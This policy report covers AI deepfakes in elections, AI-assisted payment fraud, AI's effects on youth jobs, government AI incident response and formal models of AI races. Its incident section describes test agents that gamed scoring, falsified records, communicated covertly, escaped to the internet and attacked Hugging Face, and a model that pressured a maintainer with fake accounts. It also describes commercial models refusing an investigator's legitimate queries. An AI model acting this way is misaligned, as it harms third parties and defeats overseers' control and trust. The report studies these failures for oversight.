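AI can now imitate almost anyone's face or voice, which threatens elections and payments because they depend on people knowing who is really speaking to them. Protecting them is harder than protecting people from airborne threats, because respirators and clean air work whatever people believe. AI threatens jobs in a different way, since employers may need fewer people for the same work.

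### Elections

In the 2026 US Senate race in Texas, Ken Paxton's campaign ran an ad in which an AI-generated copy of his opponent, James Talarico, wrote in a Bible with a crayon and gave an invented speech about God and gender. The ad was a deepfake, a video or recording that shows someone doing or saying something they never did. Deepfakes can also interfere with voting directly. Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received a phone call that imitated Joe Biden's voice and urged them not to vote.

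Campaigns and their supporters spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the November 2026 midterm elections, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024, according to a short item by Deck (2026) that cites the journalism institute Poynter. Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the ads. The total is small compared with the $10.8 billion that the ad-tracking company AdImpact had forecast for all political advertising in the two-year cycle.

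*Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the Wesleyan Media Project, a university research group, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI by 11 October, and that more than 70% of them did not disclose it. The share of ads with a disclaimer fell during the campaign, from 48% of 33 ads in May to 31% of 164 by September, according to the project's reports *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* and *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). The true undisclosed share may be higher, because the project finds ads partly by searching for disclaimers and is therefore more likely to miss unlabelled ones. But it also counts ads in which AI merely replaced stock footage of a handshake, so an ad without a label did not necessarily deceive anyone.

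Spending shows how widely campaigns wanted people to see the ads, but not whether the ads changed anyone's vote. In late October, Dale Leal (2026) wrote in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* that the effect on the election was yet to be seen. Older research suggests it may be small. In 2018 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, about zero effect on which candidate people chose in general elections. Those campaigns did not use convincing forgeries, though, and AI may persuade people better in conversation than in an ad. In experiments published in *Nature* in 2025, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale, several times the effect earlier studies had found for video ads.

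More than 30 US states had laws on AI in political ads by June 2026, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), a law firm's alert. Most require a label that viewers can see or hear. Colorado and Washington also require one in the file's metadata. No federal law requires labels, and a state law can do little about someone abroad who runs an open-weight video model.

Labels also give viewers limited protection. The psychologists Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky showed people a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing, and many still relied on the confession despite a specific warning that it was fake. Labelling some items can make unlabelled ones look more trustworthy, as Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found in 2020 with warnings on false headlines. Enforcement may come too late to help voters. OPB (2026), a local broadcaster, reported that in July Oregon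 officials were still investigating whether a candidate who had lost a primary in May had broken the state's disclosure law.

Provenance records help honest sources prove that their material is genuine, so they don't depend on the forger's cooperation. Under a standard called C2PA, a camera or editing program attaches a signed record of where a file came from and how it has changed. Anyone can check the signature, and later tampering invalidates it. But a screenshot loses the record, and many platforms remove or ignore it. When *Washington Post* journalists uploaded an AI video with such a record to eight platforms in October 2025, only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real. A missing record therefore doesn't show whether a file is genuine. Detailed records also create a privacy risk, because they could identify someone who filmed a protest.

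Officials can sometimes correct a fake before people vote. New Hampshire's attorney general publicly warned that the Biden call appeared to be artificial the day after voters received it and the day before the vote. The federal government fined the consultant responsible $6 million eight months later. Nobody has measured how many votes the warning saved. Some fakes are harder to respond to. In Slovakia in 2023, a recording that seemed to show a party leader discussing how to rig the election spread two days before the vote, during a legal ban on campaigning.

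Deepfakes also make it easier for politicians to dismiss genuine evidence, an advantage that researchers call the liar's dividend. Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested this on more than 15,000 American adults. Politicians who falsely called a real scandal misinformation kept more support than those who said nothing, but only when the scandal was reported in writing rather than shown on video. The experiments ran between 2020 and 2022, when convincing AI video was rare, so video may no longer offer the same protection. In a March 2026 poll cited in FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026), 85% of Americans expected AI political content to spread misinformation about the midterms. Officials who warn that anything could be fake may therefore help politicians who lie about real evidence.

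Banning deepfakes outright threatens legitimate speech. A California ban also covered satire and criticism of politicians, and a federal judge blocked most of it for that reason in October 2024, after the maker of a parody of Kamala Harris sued. A narrow law against false information about when, where or how to vote would restrict much less speech and still cover some of the most harmful fakes.

### Payments and identity

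In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, sent criminals about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of the chief financial officer and several colleagues. Other criminals use the same technology to defraud families, cloning a grandchild's voice from a short recording.

According to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), British consumers lost £460 million in 2023 to authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which a criminal tricks someone into sending money. Reported fraud losses of all kinds came to £1.3 billion in 2025. AISI says criminals already use AI to make scams more convincing, but neither figure separates out fraud that used AI, so AI's share of the losses is unknown.

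A call-back check is probably the cheapest defence. Whoever receives a request for money hangs up and rings the supposed sender on a number they already had, which a criminal with a cloned voice usually cannot answer. A private question can also expose an impostor. In 2024 a caller who sounded like Ferrari's chief executive hung up when another executive asked him which book he had just recommended. These checks don't help victims of romance scams, who have only ever known the criminal. They can make an average of 9.7 payments before they realise, according to the banking trade body UK Finance (2026).

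Delaying payments gives victims time to reconsider and banks time to investigate. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a suspicious payment for up to 72 extra hours. But scams are rare, so a filter can delay far more honest payments than scams. Suppose a bank handles a million payments a day, 100 of which are scams. If its filter catches 80% of the scams and wrongly flags 0.5% of the other payments, it would stop 80 scams and delay about 5,000 honest payments, some of them wages or house deposits. Banks can reduce this burden by delaying only large payments to new recipients.

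A digital identity that relies on a cryptographic key in a phone or card helps when a criminal poses as the customer, because copying the customer's face does not give the criminal the key. It does not protect a customer who is tricked into approving the payment.

#### Making banks pay

Since October 2024, British banks and other payment firms have had to reimburse victims of authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which criminals trick people into sending them money. They must repay up to £85,000 per claim, normally within five business days. The firm that sent the money and the firm that received it each pay half, so both have a reason to stop the fraud. Firms may deduct up to £100 and refuse customers who took too little care, unless the customer was vulnerable. The rules exclude international payments and payments to cryptocurrency exchanges.

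In the scheme's first year, the monthly value of APP scams was about 21% below its 2023 average, a fall equivalent to £73 million a year. Firms refunded 65% of losses, up from 54%. The regulator's higher figure of 88% for the 18 months to March 2026 excludes transactions that the rules do not cover (PSR, 2026).

It is hard to know how much of the fall the scheme caused, because it applied to every firm at once, leaving no comparison group. Frontier Economics' best evidence that the scheme helped is that fraud fell most at the firms where it had been highest. UK Finance reports that APP fraud rose by 19% in 2025, but its figures count claims in the year a bank closes them, so they include older scams, and they also cover business and international payments. Frontier Economics dated each scam by when it happened, but many victims of recent investment and romance scams had not yet come forward,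 so the true fall may be smaller than 21%.

The scheme costs payment firms an extra £44 million to £56 million a year for prevention and administration, which leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. Frontier Economics also tested adding £18 million for a likely fall in scams that victims had not yet reported, and subtracting £39 million in case the scheme had caused the whole rise in international scams. With both adjustments, the result ranges from a loss of £4 million to a gain of £8 million. These figures exclude the distress that victims avoid and any growth in AI-assisted fraud that the scheme prevented. There is good evidence that the scheme moves losses from victims to banks, but weaker evidence that it reduces fraud overall.

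Guaranteed refunds could also make customers careless. That doesn't seem to have happened, perhaps because only 24% of consumers knew about the scheme. Firms rejected 3% of claims for lack of care.

The banks complain that they alone must reimburse victims, although most scams begin online or by phone. Their complaint is reasonable, because a platform that earns money from a fraudulent ad has little financial reason to remove it. In November 2025, EU negotiators agreed that platforms should repay banks for a fraud if the platforms knew about the fraudulent content and left it up. This rule could also encourage platforms to delete honest posts whenever someone complains, so users need a quick way to appeal.

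### Jobs

AI can reduce employment by doing tasks that people used to do, or increase it by making workers more productive and their products cheaper. DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), a French treasury study, concludes that research cannot yet determine the total effect, partly because few firms use AI much.

The most worrying evidence concerns young Americans. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records up to June 2026. It finds that among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. The gap was 15% a year earlier. The 19% gap arose because employment in the exposed group fell by about 11% from November 2022 while the comparison group grew by about 10% (0.89 ÷ 1.10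 ≈ 0.81). Most of the change came from employers hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

The gap remained when the researchers left out technology firms and controlled for interest rates, but it shrank when they controlled for education. Some of the trends began before generative AI was widespread, and the gap is larger in their data than in national surveys. The researchers do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap.

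French data show a similar change in hiring but no clear loss of jobs overall. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022. The difference amounts to 75,000 fewer permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*. Fewer contracts also ended, and total employment at firms that used AI heavily did not differ significantly from that at other firms. In Canada, Statistics Canada found little evidence that AI caused the fall in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Hiring also fell there in jobs with little exposure to AI.

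AI may well be closing off some entry-level jobs, but there is no sign yet of mass unemployment. This is awkward for governments because most income protection is for people who have lost a job, not those who never got one.

| Measure | When it helps | Whom it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment insurance | Within weeks of a claim | New graduates and many self-employed people |
| Wage insurance | When a worker takes a lower-paid job | People who cannot find any job |
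| Retraining | After months or years | People who cannot afford to study, or who train for jobs that AI then changes |
| Automatic triggers | Soon after official data cross a threshold | Groups too small to move the national figures |

Unemployment insurance has the strongest record of protecting living standards. Jonathan Gruber estimated in 1997 that without it, Americans who lost their jobs would cut food spending by 22% instead of 7%. But generous benefits can lengthen job searches somewhat.

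Wage insurance pays part of the difference between a worker's old and new wages. An American programme for workers over 50 who lost their jobs to foreign trade paid half the difference, up to $10,000 over two years. Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive found in 2024 that the programme got people back to work sooner and roughly paid for itself. A Canadian trial in the 1990s found only small effects, so the American result may not hold for other workers.

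The results of retraining depend heavily on the programme. In a large American trial, access to federally funded training had not clearly raised earnings after two and a half years. Programmes that select applicants carefully and train them for particular local employers have raised earnings by more than 10% in several randomised trials. But these programmes are hard to expand quickly, and choosing an occupation to train people for is risky when AI may soon change it.

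Automatic triggers start or extend support without a new vote. A trigger could have extended the American top-up of $600 a week to unemployment benefits, which expired in July 2020 during a political dispute although unemployment was about 10%. But a trigger based on national unemployment can miss job losses concentrated in one group. Suppose young workers in jobs exposed to AI make up 3% of the workforce and 11% of them become unemployed. National unemployment would rise by only 0.33 percentage points, too little to activate a trigger set at half a point.

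Tying payments to layoffs that employers blame on AI would also work badly, because employers sometimes blame AI for layoffs they make for other reasons, as DG Trésor notes. It would be better to trigger payments when youth hiring falls sharply, whatever the cause, and not to require a work record.

### Trust, spare capacity and civil liberties

These measures need enough staff to cope with a sudden surge. If the bank with 5,000 wrongly held payments spends ten minutes on each, it needs more than 100 full-time staff every day. In 2020, the US Congress chose a flat $600 weekly unemployment supplement partly because many states' computers were too old to calculate a share of each person's lost wages. As a result, many people received more than they had earned at work. Weak identity checks also let criminals claim benefits. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending,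 estimated that fraud in pandemic unemployment benefits totaled $100 billion to $135 billion. When states added face scans to stop impostors, some honest claimants waited weeks for money they urgently needed.

Funding extra staff does not create trust, which takes longer to build. A voter who thinks election officials favour one party will ignore their corrections. Criminals often pose as a bank's fraud department, so a customer who has learned to be suspicious may hang up on the real one. Banks and election offices can tell people before a crisis which number or website to use, and local officials from rival parties can issue corrections together. In early 2025 the US government cut support for such preparation by ending its funding for a centre that local election offices used to share warnings about threats.

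Stronger checks can also exclude the people they are meant to protect. In the Indian state of Jharkhand, researchers found that requiring fingerprint checks for subsidised food did not reduce theft from the programme, but cut benefits by about 10% for people who had not registered an identity number. Since 2025, police in Singapore have been able to restrict a person's bank account for 30 days at a time if they believe the person is about to pay a scammer. This may save someone's pension, but it also lets officials overrule a competent adult. Such powers should expire quickly and allow an appeal to a person rather than a machine. Anyone without a smartphone or a readable fingerprint should be able to prove their identity at a counter.

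## How should governments detect and respond to serious AI incidents?

Governments rarely have as direct a view of AI as banks have of payments. A bank can hold a suspicious payment because the payment passes through its own systems. When an AI agent does something dangerous, the evidence is usually held by the company running it or by the victim. In the best-documented case of 2026, each had only half of the evidence.

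### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI used a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could break into software. It switched off some safeguards so the results would show the models' full ability. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. An unreleased research model caused most of what followed, and the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol contributed less.

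Some of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat. They found out how to leave messages for one another, and on 8 July they got onto the internet.

The main outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who did the work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, mainly to find clues about how the test was scored. Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway. The attack gained them nothing, because they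 were trying to get round a check that OpenAI's version of the test did not contain.

Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, collected passwords and keys, and downloaded four private collections of code, according to OpenAI's technical report. They also misused a customer's application at Modal, a cloud company, and an account at another service. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no sign of tampering with the models that the public downloads from its site. Many of the agents stopped on 12 July, though Wijk and colleagues could not establish why, and Hugging Face shut out the rest.

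OpenAI had several chances to intervene before the attack, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported.

| Date | What the companies knew |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff advise that the test can continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal software service, rebuilds it and resumes testing two days later |
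| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in by AI agents but does not know whose they are |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether its own data are affected |
| 20 July | OpenAI realises that its agents were probably responsible and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

### A government test goes wrong

That same month, the UK AI Security Institute had its own incident while testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that no harm resulted. When researchers replayed the scenario, telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make an attack less likely.

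In *What the AISI incident teaches us about modern cyber resilience* (2026), Public Digital praised the institute for publishing a detailed account. Openness is especially important because the institute is also helping to plan Britain's response to such incidents. A body that might cause an incident should not be the only one that investigates it.

### Why the response was slow

The break-in at Hugging Face took three days. OpenAI worked out what the agents had done 12 days after they returned to the internet. Some of that delay came from divided responsibility. One group of people had noticed the message board in May, but a different group handled the July alarm, and the leaders in charge of the July response did not realise that agents were communicating. OpenAI has since promised to set out which behaviour staff must escalate and who can stop a test. Its staff will get an alert within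 30 minutes of certain problems, CyberScoop reported.

Hugging Face was faster, partly because it used AI to sort through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. But the commercial models it tried first blocked its requests because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator's questions from an attacker's. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on its own machines. Government response teams could easily face the same problem, so they should choose and test a model before they need it.

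Outsiders know this much about the incident because OpenAI cooperated. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at its offices and read roughly 1,300 records of agents' reasoning and actions, largely with the help of AI tools that they said were often unreliable. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove any non-public information from their report, though they wrote that the report discloses any important removal. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's response to the incident. The investigators also disclosed that some of their judgement calls reflected a worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators.

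Wijk and colleagues considered the exercise an excellent precedent. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, found its limits "terrifying". Both views are reasonable. OpenAI shared far more than any law clearly required, but the next company could refuse, and most governments would have no quick way to make it open its records.

Harm can also occur in a country with no authority over the developer. A security executive quoted in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) said that an OpenAI agent got into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and that the breach took months to detect and disclose. Australian officials could investigate their own servers, but the records of what the agent was trying to do were in the United States.

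### What a response system has to do

A government cannot watch every test, so detection has to start inside companies and with the people harmed. The government can require developers to monitor their agents and keep the records, and it can give employees and the public somewhere to report what they see.

Reporting is useful partly because it brings together evidence from people who don't know they are looking at the same event. Hugging Face told the police about the break-in. Its investigation had uncovered the name of an OpenAI server, the same service that OpenAI had found compromised on 5 July. An office with reports from both companies might have connected the two reports days earlier.

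Someone then has to classify the incident, so that a serious one reaches people who can act on it. A scale based only on harm would rate the Hugging Face attack fairly low, since nobody was hurt and the agents took little data. Nuclear regulators also count the loss of safeguards. A 1989 fire at the Vandellòs plant in Spain released no radiation, but it rates 3 on a seven-level international scale because it disabled safety systems. On a similar scale for AI, 1,200 agents escaping their restrictions would rank high regardless of how much data they took.

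Containment means stopping the system without destroying the evidence. OpenAI's first attempt, on 5 July, closed one route and preserved the records, but agents found another route within a day of the tests restarting. After 20 July it blocked the test, and it later locked away the research model's weights. A government could require independent approval before a company restarts a test in which an AI system escaped its limits. None of these measures work for an open-weight model running on a criminal's machines. Officials would instead depend on cloud companies to cut off rented servers, and on how well potential victims had prepared.

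Officials can make public statements before anyone knows the cause of an incident. Hugging Face told its users to replace their access keys while it was still investigating, and its announcement later helped OpenAI recognise its own part in the incident. Officials can usually explain what people should do without describing how the attack worked.

Investigation takes longer and needs people who didn't run the system. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and allow deeper investigation of the worst ones. Somebody also has to check months later that the company made the changes it promised, and the inquiry at OpenAI did not cover this.

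### What aviation's near misses can teach

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew descended too early, and all 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's.

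The United States set up a confidential reporting system for aviation in 1976. Pilots and air traffic controllers send reports to NASA, which does not regulate them, and NASA removes the names before sharing what it learns. The Federal Aviation Administration normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. Crimes and accidents are not protected.

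In late May, OpenAI's staff saw a near miss much like the United crew's. A report at the time might have led someone to ask whether agents in other tests or at other companies were doing the same thing.

Aviation is an imperfect model for AI incident reporting. Thousands of crews fly the same types of aircraft for decades, so a lesson from one flight stays useful for years, whereas developers replace their models within months. Removing names from a report also does little to hide its source when only a handful of companies could have filed it. Pilots have a personal reason to report mistakes, since doing so may save their own lives, while an engineer's report may do nothing but embarrass their employer. Developers also deliberately provoke bad behaviour to study it, so a rule that counted every alarming test result as an incident would penalise the companies that test most thoroughly. A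 better rule would count cases in which a system got past a limit that its developer expected to hold.

### Britain's October package

Britain announced plans for several of these stages on 12 October 2026. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, the AI minister promised a specialist capability to respond to major incidents involving AI agents (Narayan, 2026). The AI Security Institute, the National Cyber Security Centre and the department for digital policy are drawing up the plans. The Cabinet Office expects that such an incident could move faster and spread wider than the emergencies governments usually prepare for. Narayan gave no budget, staffing or start date. He also extended pilots that use frontier models to find flaws in government software.

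The legal changes are less certain. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was before the House of Lords in October, covers essential services such as health, energy and drinking water. Muncaster reported that the government would amend it to deal with AI, but Narayan told Parliament only that ministers were considering how to strengthen the regime, including how organisations could identify and report near misses. He did not say who would have to report or whether that would include AI developers. The choice matters because a hospital can report that an AI agent broke into its records, but only the developer could have reported the warning signs in May.

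The package also relies on independent testing. The AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical specialists and was testing new models in October, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. According to Muncaster, the US government had earlier blocked testing bodies outside the United States from accessing such models, and access resumed only after talks with Washington and the developers. Britain therefore depends partly on American consent to spot dangerous behaviour before models are released.

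Security companies broadly welcomed the plans. Carla Baker of Palo Alto Networks warned that reporting would achieve little unless organisations also monitored their agents in real time. Her company would gain from a rule requiring this monitoring, but OpenAI's missed alerts support her point. Richard Wainwright of Okta wanted the government to consider kill switches. A kill switch would stop agents only on systems that its owner controls. Someone must also decide to use it, and OpenAI chose not to stop its test on 27 June when it could have.

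The need became more pressing in late November, when Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that there was evidence that AI had assisted a cyberattack on the work and pensions ministry, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). He wants the G20 countries to reach an agreement on AI in 2027. In December, think tanks were still publishing advice for his government, such as the Institute for Government's *Five ways the government needs to be ready for AI disruption*.

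### What must developers report in Europe and California?

The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 already require reports from developers of the most capable models.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| What developers must report | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, serious harm to property or the environment | Death or injury from loss of control or from unauthorised access to a model's weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer to evade controls in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely |
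| To whom | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| How soon | Without undue delay; the voluntary code of practice sets limits of 2 to 15 days | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

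It is unclear whether the attack on Hugging Face met either definition. California counts a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and this attack fell far short of both. The provision on deception might apply, because Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the records they assessed, though on a small scale and mainly to fool the test's scoring. But the law excludes behaviour during a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking and never intended the agents to escape, so lawyers could argue for or against applying the exclusion.

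The EU's AI Act mostly covers models that companies put on the market. Its reporting rules may not apply to the unreleased model that carried out most of the Hugging Face breach, as The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* pointed out. They could still apply to GPT-5.6 Sol. Regulators may soon test these limits, since the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December, according to Reuters, citing a Bloomberg report published on the 4th.

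When a reporting period starts can matter more than how long it lasts. If OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, California's 15-day period ended on 4 August, two weeks after the company told the public. If the period had started with what its staff saw around 26 May, a report would have been due by about 10 June, a month before the attack. Neither law clearly required a report in May, because nothing had yet gone badly wrong, but a requirement to report near misses would cover such cases.

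### Objections to reporting

Companies worry that reports will reveal trade secrets or help attackers. The second danger is serious because a government file of unfixed weaknesses would attract spies. In January 2024 hackers broke into a system where CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, kept security assessments of chemical plants. Officials can reduce the risk by asking for little technical detail at first and ordering the company to preserve the rest. California exempts incident reports from its public-records law. OpenAI's conduct suggests that secrecy need not last long. It privately told the maker of the affected software about the flaws, then published a detailed account five weeks after announcing its role.

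A duty to report could also make people less candid. Engineers who expect a regulator to read their messages may stop writing down their doubts, and a company may prefer not to look for problems it would have to disclose. Aviation regulators addressed this by protecting people who report near misses, while still punishing crimes and investigating accidents. For AI, governments could fine companies for hiding an incident but not for reporting one promptly, and protect employees who go to the regulator themselves. Companies would still have an incentive not to look for problems, so monitoring has to be mandatory too.

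The last worry is that officials will receive more reports than they can review. British banks and other firms send the authorities more than 850,000 reports of suspected money laundering a year, partly because they risk punishment for missing a crime but not for reporting an innocent customer. AI could produce far more reports, because one evaluation may launch tens of thousands of agents. If each agent that broke a rule counted separately, the Hugging Face case would have generated about 1,200 reports. Officials could ask for one report on each set of linked events and a quarterly summary of minor near misses. They would still need enough technical staff to recognise urgent reports. Governments should also share serious warnings quickly with other affected governments, which is a reason to set up an incident channel between the United States and China.

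## Why does the fear of falling behind lead to less caution?

Two governments can warn each other about AI incidents and still both develop AI faster than either thinks is safe. The usual explanation is race dynamics, the incentives that push competitors to trade safety for speed because each fears the other will win. A small invented game shows how this can happen even when neither side is reckless.

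Two states compete for a prize worth 100, perhaps a lasting advantage in an important industry. Each can be careful or fast. A disaster would destroy the prize for both, and its probability is 5% if both are careful, 15% if one is fast and 30% if both are fast. Without a disaster, two states that make the same choice are equally likely to win, but a fast state beats a careful one 80% of the time. If both are careful, each can expect 0.95 × 50 = 47.5, whereas a state that is fast while its rival is careful can expect 0.85 × 80 = 68.

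| A state's expected payoff | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| If it is careful | 47.5 | 17 |
| If it is fast | 68 | 35 |

Going fast is the better choice in both columns, so both states do it and get 35 each, when they could have had 47.5 each by both being careful. A state that goes fast alone leaves its careful rival 30.5 worse off. Of that loss, 5 comes from the extra risk of disaster. This is a hazard externality, the part of the danger from one actor's speed that falls on others and that the actor therefore ignores. The other 25.5 is the chance of winning that the rival loses to the fast state.

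The result depends heavily on how much speed helps. If a state that races alone wins only 55% of the time, it gets 46.75 and its careful rival gets 38.25. Each state then does best by being careful, whatever its rival does. At 57%, each does best by doing the opposite of the other, so one would probably race while the other held back.

In the 80% and 55% versions, a state doesn't need to guess what its rival will do, because the same choice is best either way. Fear has more influence if the fastest state alone determines the danger. Suppose the risk is 30% whenever anyone is fast, and a lone fast state wins 65% of the time. It then gets 45.5, slightly less than the 47.5 from mutual caution, while its careful rival gets 24.5. Each state now does best by matching the other's choice, so a state that sees more than a 16% chance that its rival is fast does better by being fast too. A fairly mild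 suspicion could therefore leave two states that both prefer mutual caution with 35 each.

### What happens when rivals know how close they are?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the best-known formal model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

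A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the teams don't mind who wins, and at e = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster. When μ is high, skill matters much more than cutting corners.

Each team chooses the safety level s that is best for it given what the others choose. In the simplest case, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If one of n teams cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/μ. The team wins with probability 1/n, and the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster if it does, so the expected loss is ε/n. The two balance at s = μ/(en), or at full safety if this is above 1. Safety therefore falls as the number of teams (n) or their hostility (e) increases, and rises with the importance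 of skill (μ).

The model has two other cases, one in which each team knows its own capability and one in which everyone knows everyone's. The formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| | Nobody's capability known | Each team knows its own | Everyone's known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
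| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Surprisingly, the race is safest when no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own. When capabilities are public, the leading team sets its safety level at its lead over the second team divided by the enmity between teams (e), so it cuts corners if the second team is close and takes full precautions if the second team is far behind. Public knowledge can still be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and skill matters less, as the last row shows. Adding teams can also reduce the danger when capabilities are private and skill matters a lot, because only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

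Two papers apply similar reasoning to states. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) model a race for a powerful and dangerous military technology. They find that races are usually more dangerous when a small advantage in performance greatly raises the chance of victory. The same is true of the invented game, where both states race at 80% and neither does at 55%. Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that when capabilities are revealed, states compete less if they learn they are far apart and harder if they learn they are close.

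Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, ask when a state would deploy a technology before learning how to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state is not very capable, that state holds back unless it catches up. A capable state close behind a very hostile leader is more likely to skimp on safety. The narrow American lead that Chan described puts the United States and China nearer to the second case, at least if both governments see the contest as decisive.

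### Hidden progress and distrust

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose once and then wait for the result, whereas real competitors can watch each other and respond. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to advance, while safety research moves forward at a fixed, slower speed. There is no danger unless the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, at which point both firms face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms can race at full speed or "pace", which means staying level with safety research.

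The outcome depends on how dangerous a race would be. The firms' top speed is set at 1, and safety research moves at speed g. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. If the hazard of racing is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot keep up a joint pace, because each gains by racing whatever the other does. If the hazard is above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable but permanent racing is not. Between the two thresholds, both are stable.

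With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, if two level firms both pace, each expects a value of 0.40 per unit of current profit, compared with 0.345 if both race. But a firm slightly ahead gets only 0.340 if it slows down while its rival keeps racing, so it races too. Like the states in the 30% game, each firm would be careful if it could count on the other to do the same. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, and so does greater danger, because firms have less reason to hold back when they see little risk.

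Secrecy makes pacing harder. AI companies use new models internally before they release them, as the Hugging Face attack showed. If progress stays hidden for a time L, a firm can break the pace for that long and gain an advantage of (1 − g)L before its rival reacts. In the middle range of danger, firms keep pacing only if L is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could shorten L by letting outside evaluators such as METR track their internal research.

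*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a companion paper, examines distrust more closely. In its model, a firm that stops cannot start again, and the danger comes from developing the technology rather than using it. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point. If firms take long enough to notice, neither may ever stop, making disaster certain, because a firm that stopped first would fall behind for too long before its rival noticed.

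In the model, each firm may also suspect that the other will never stop. Every equilibrium ends in disaster when trust is low, but two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever when trust is high. At intermediate levels of trust, either result is possible, and detecting a stop faster can at first make things worse because each firm is tempted to wait until it has confirmed that the other stopped first.

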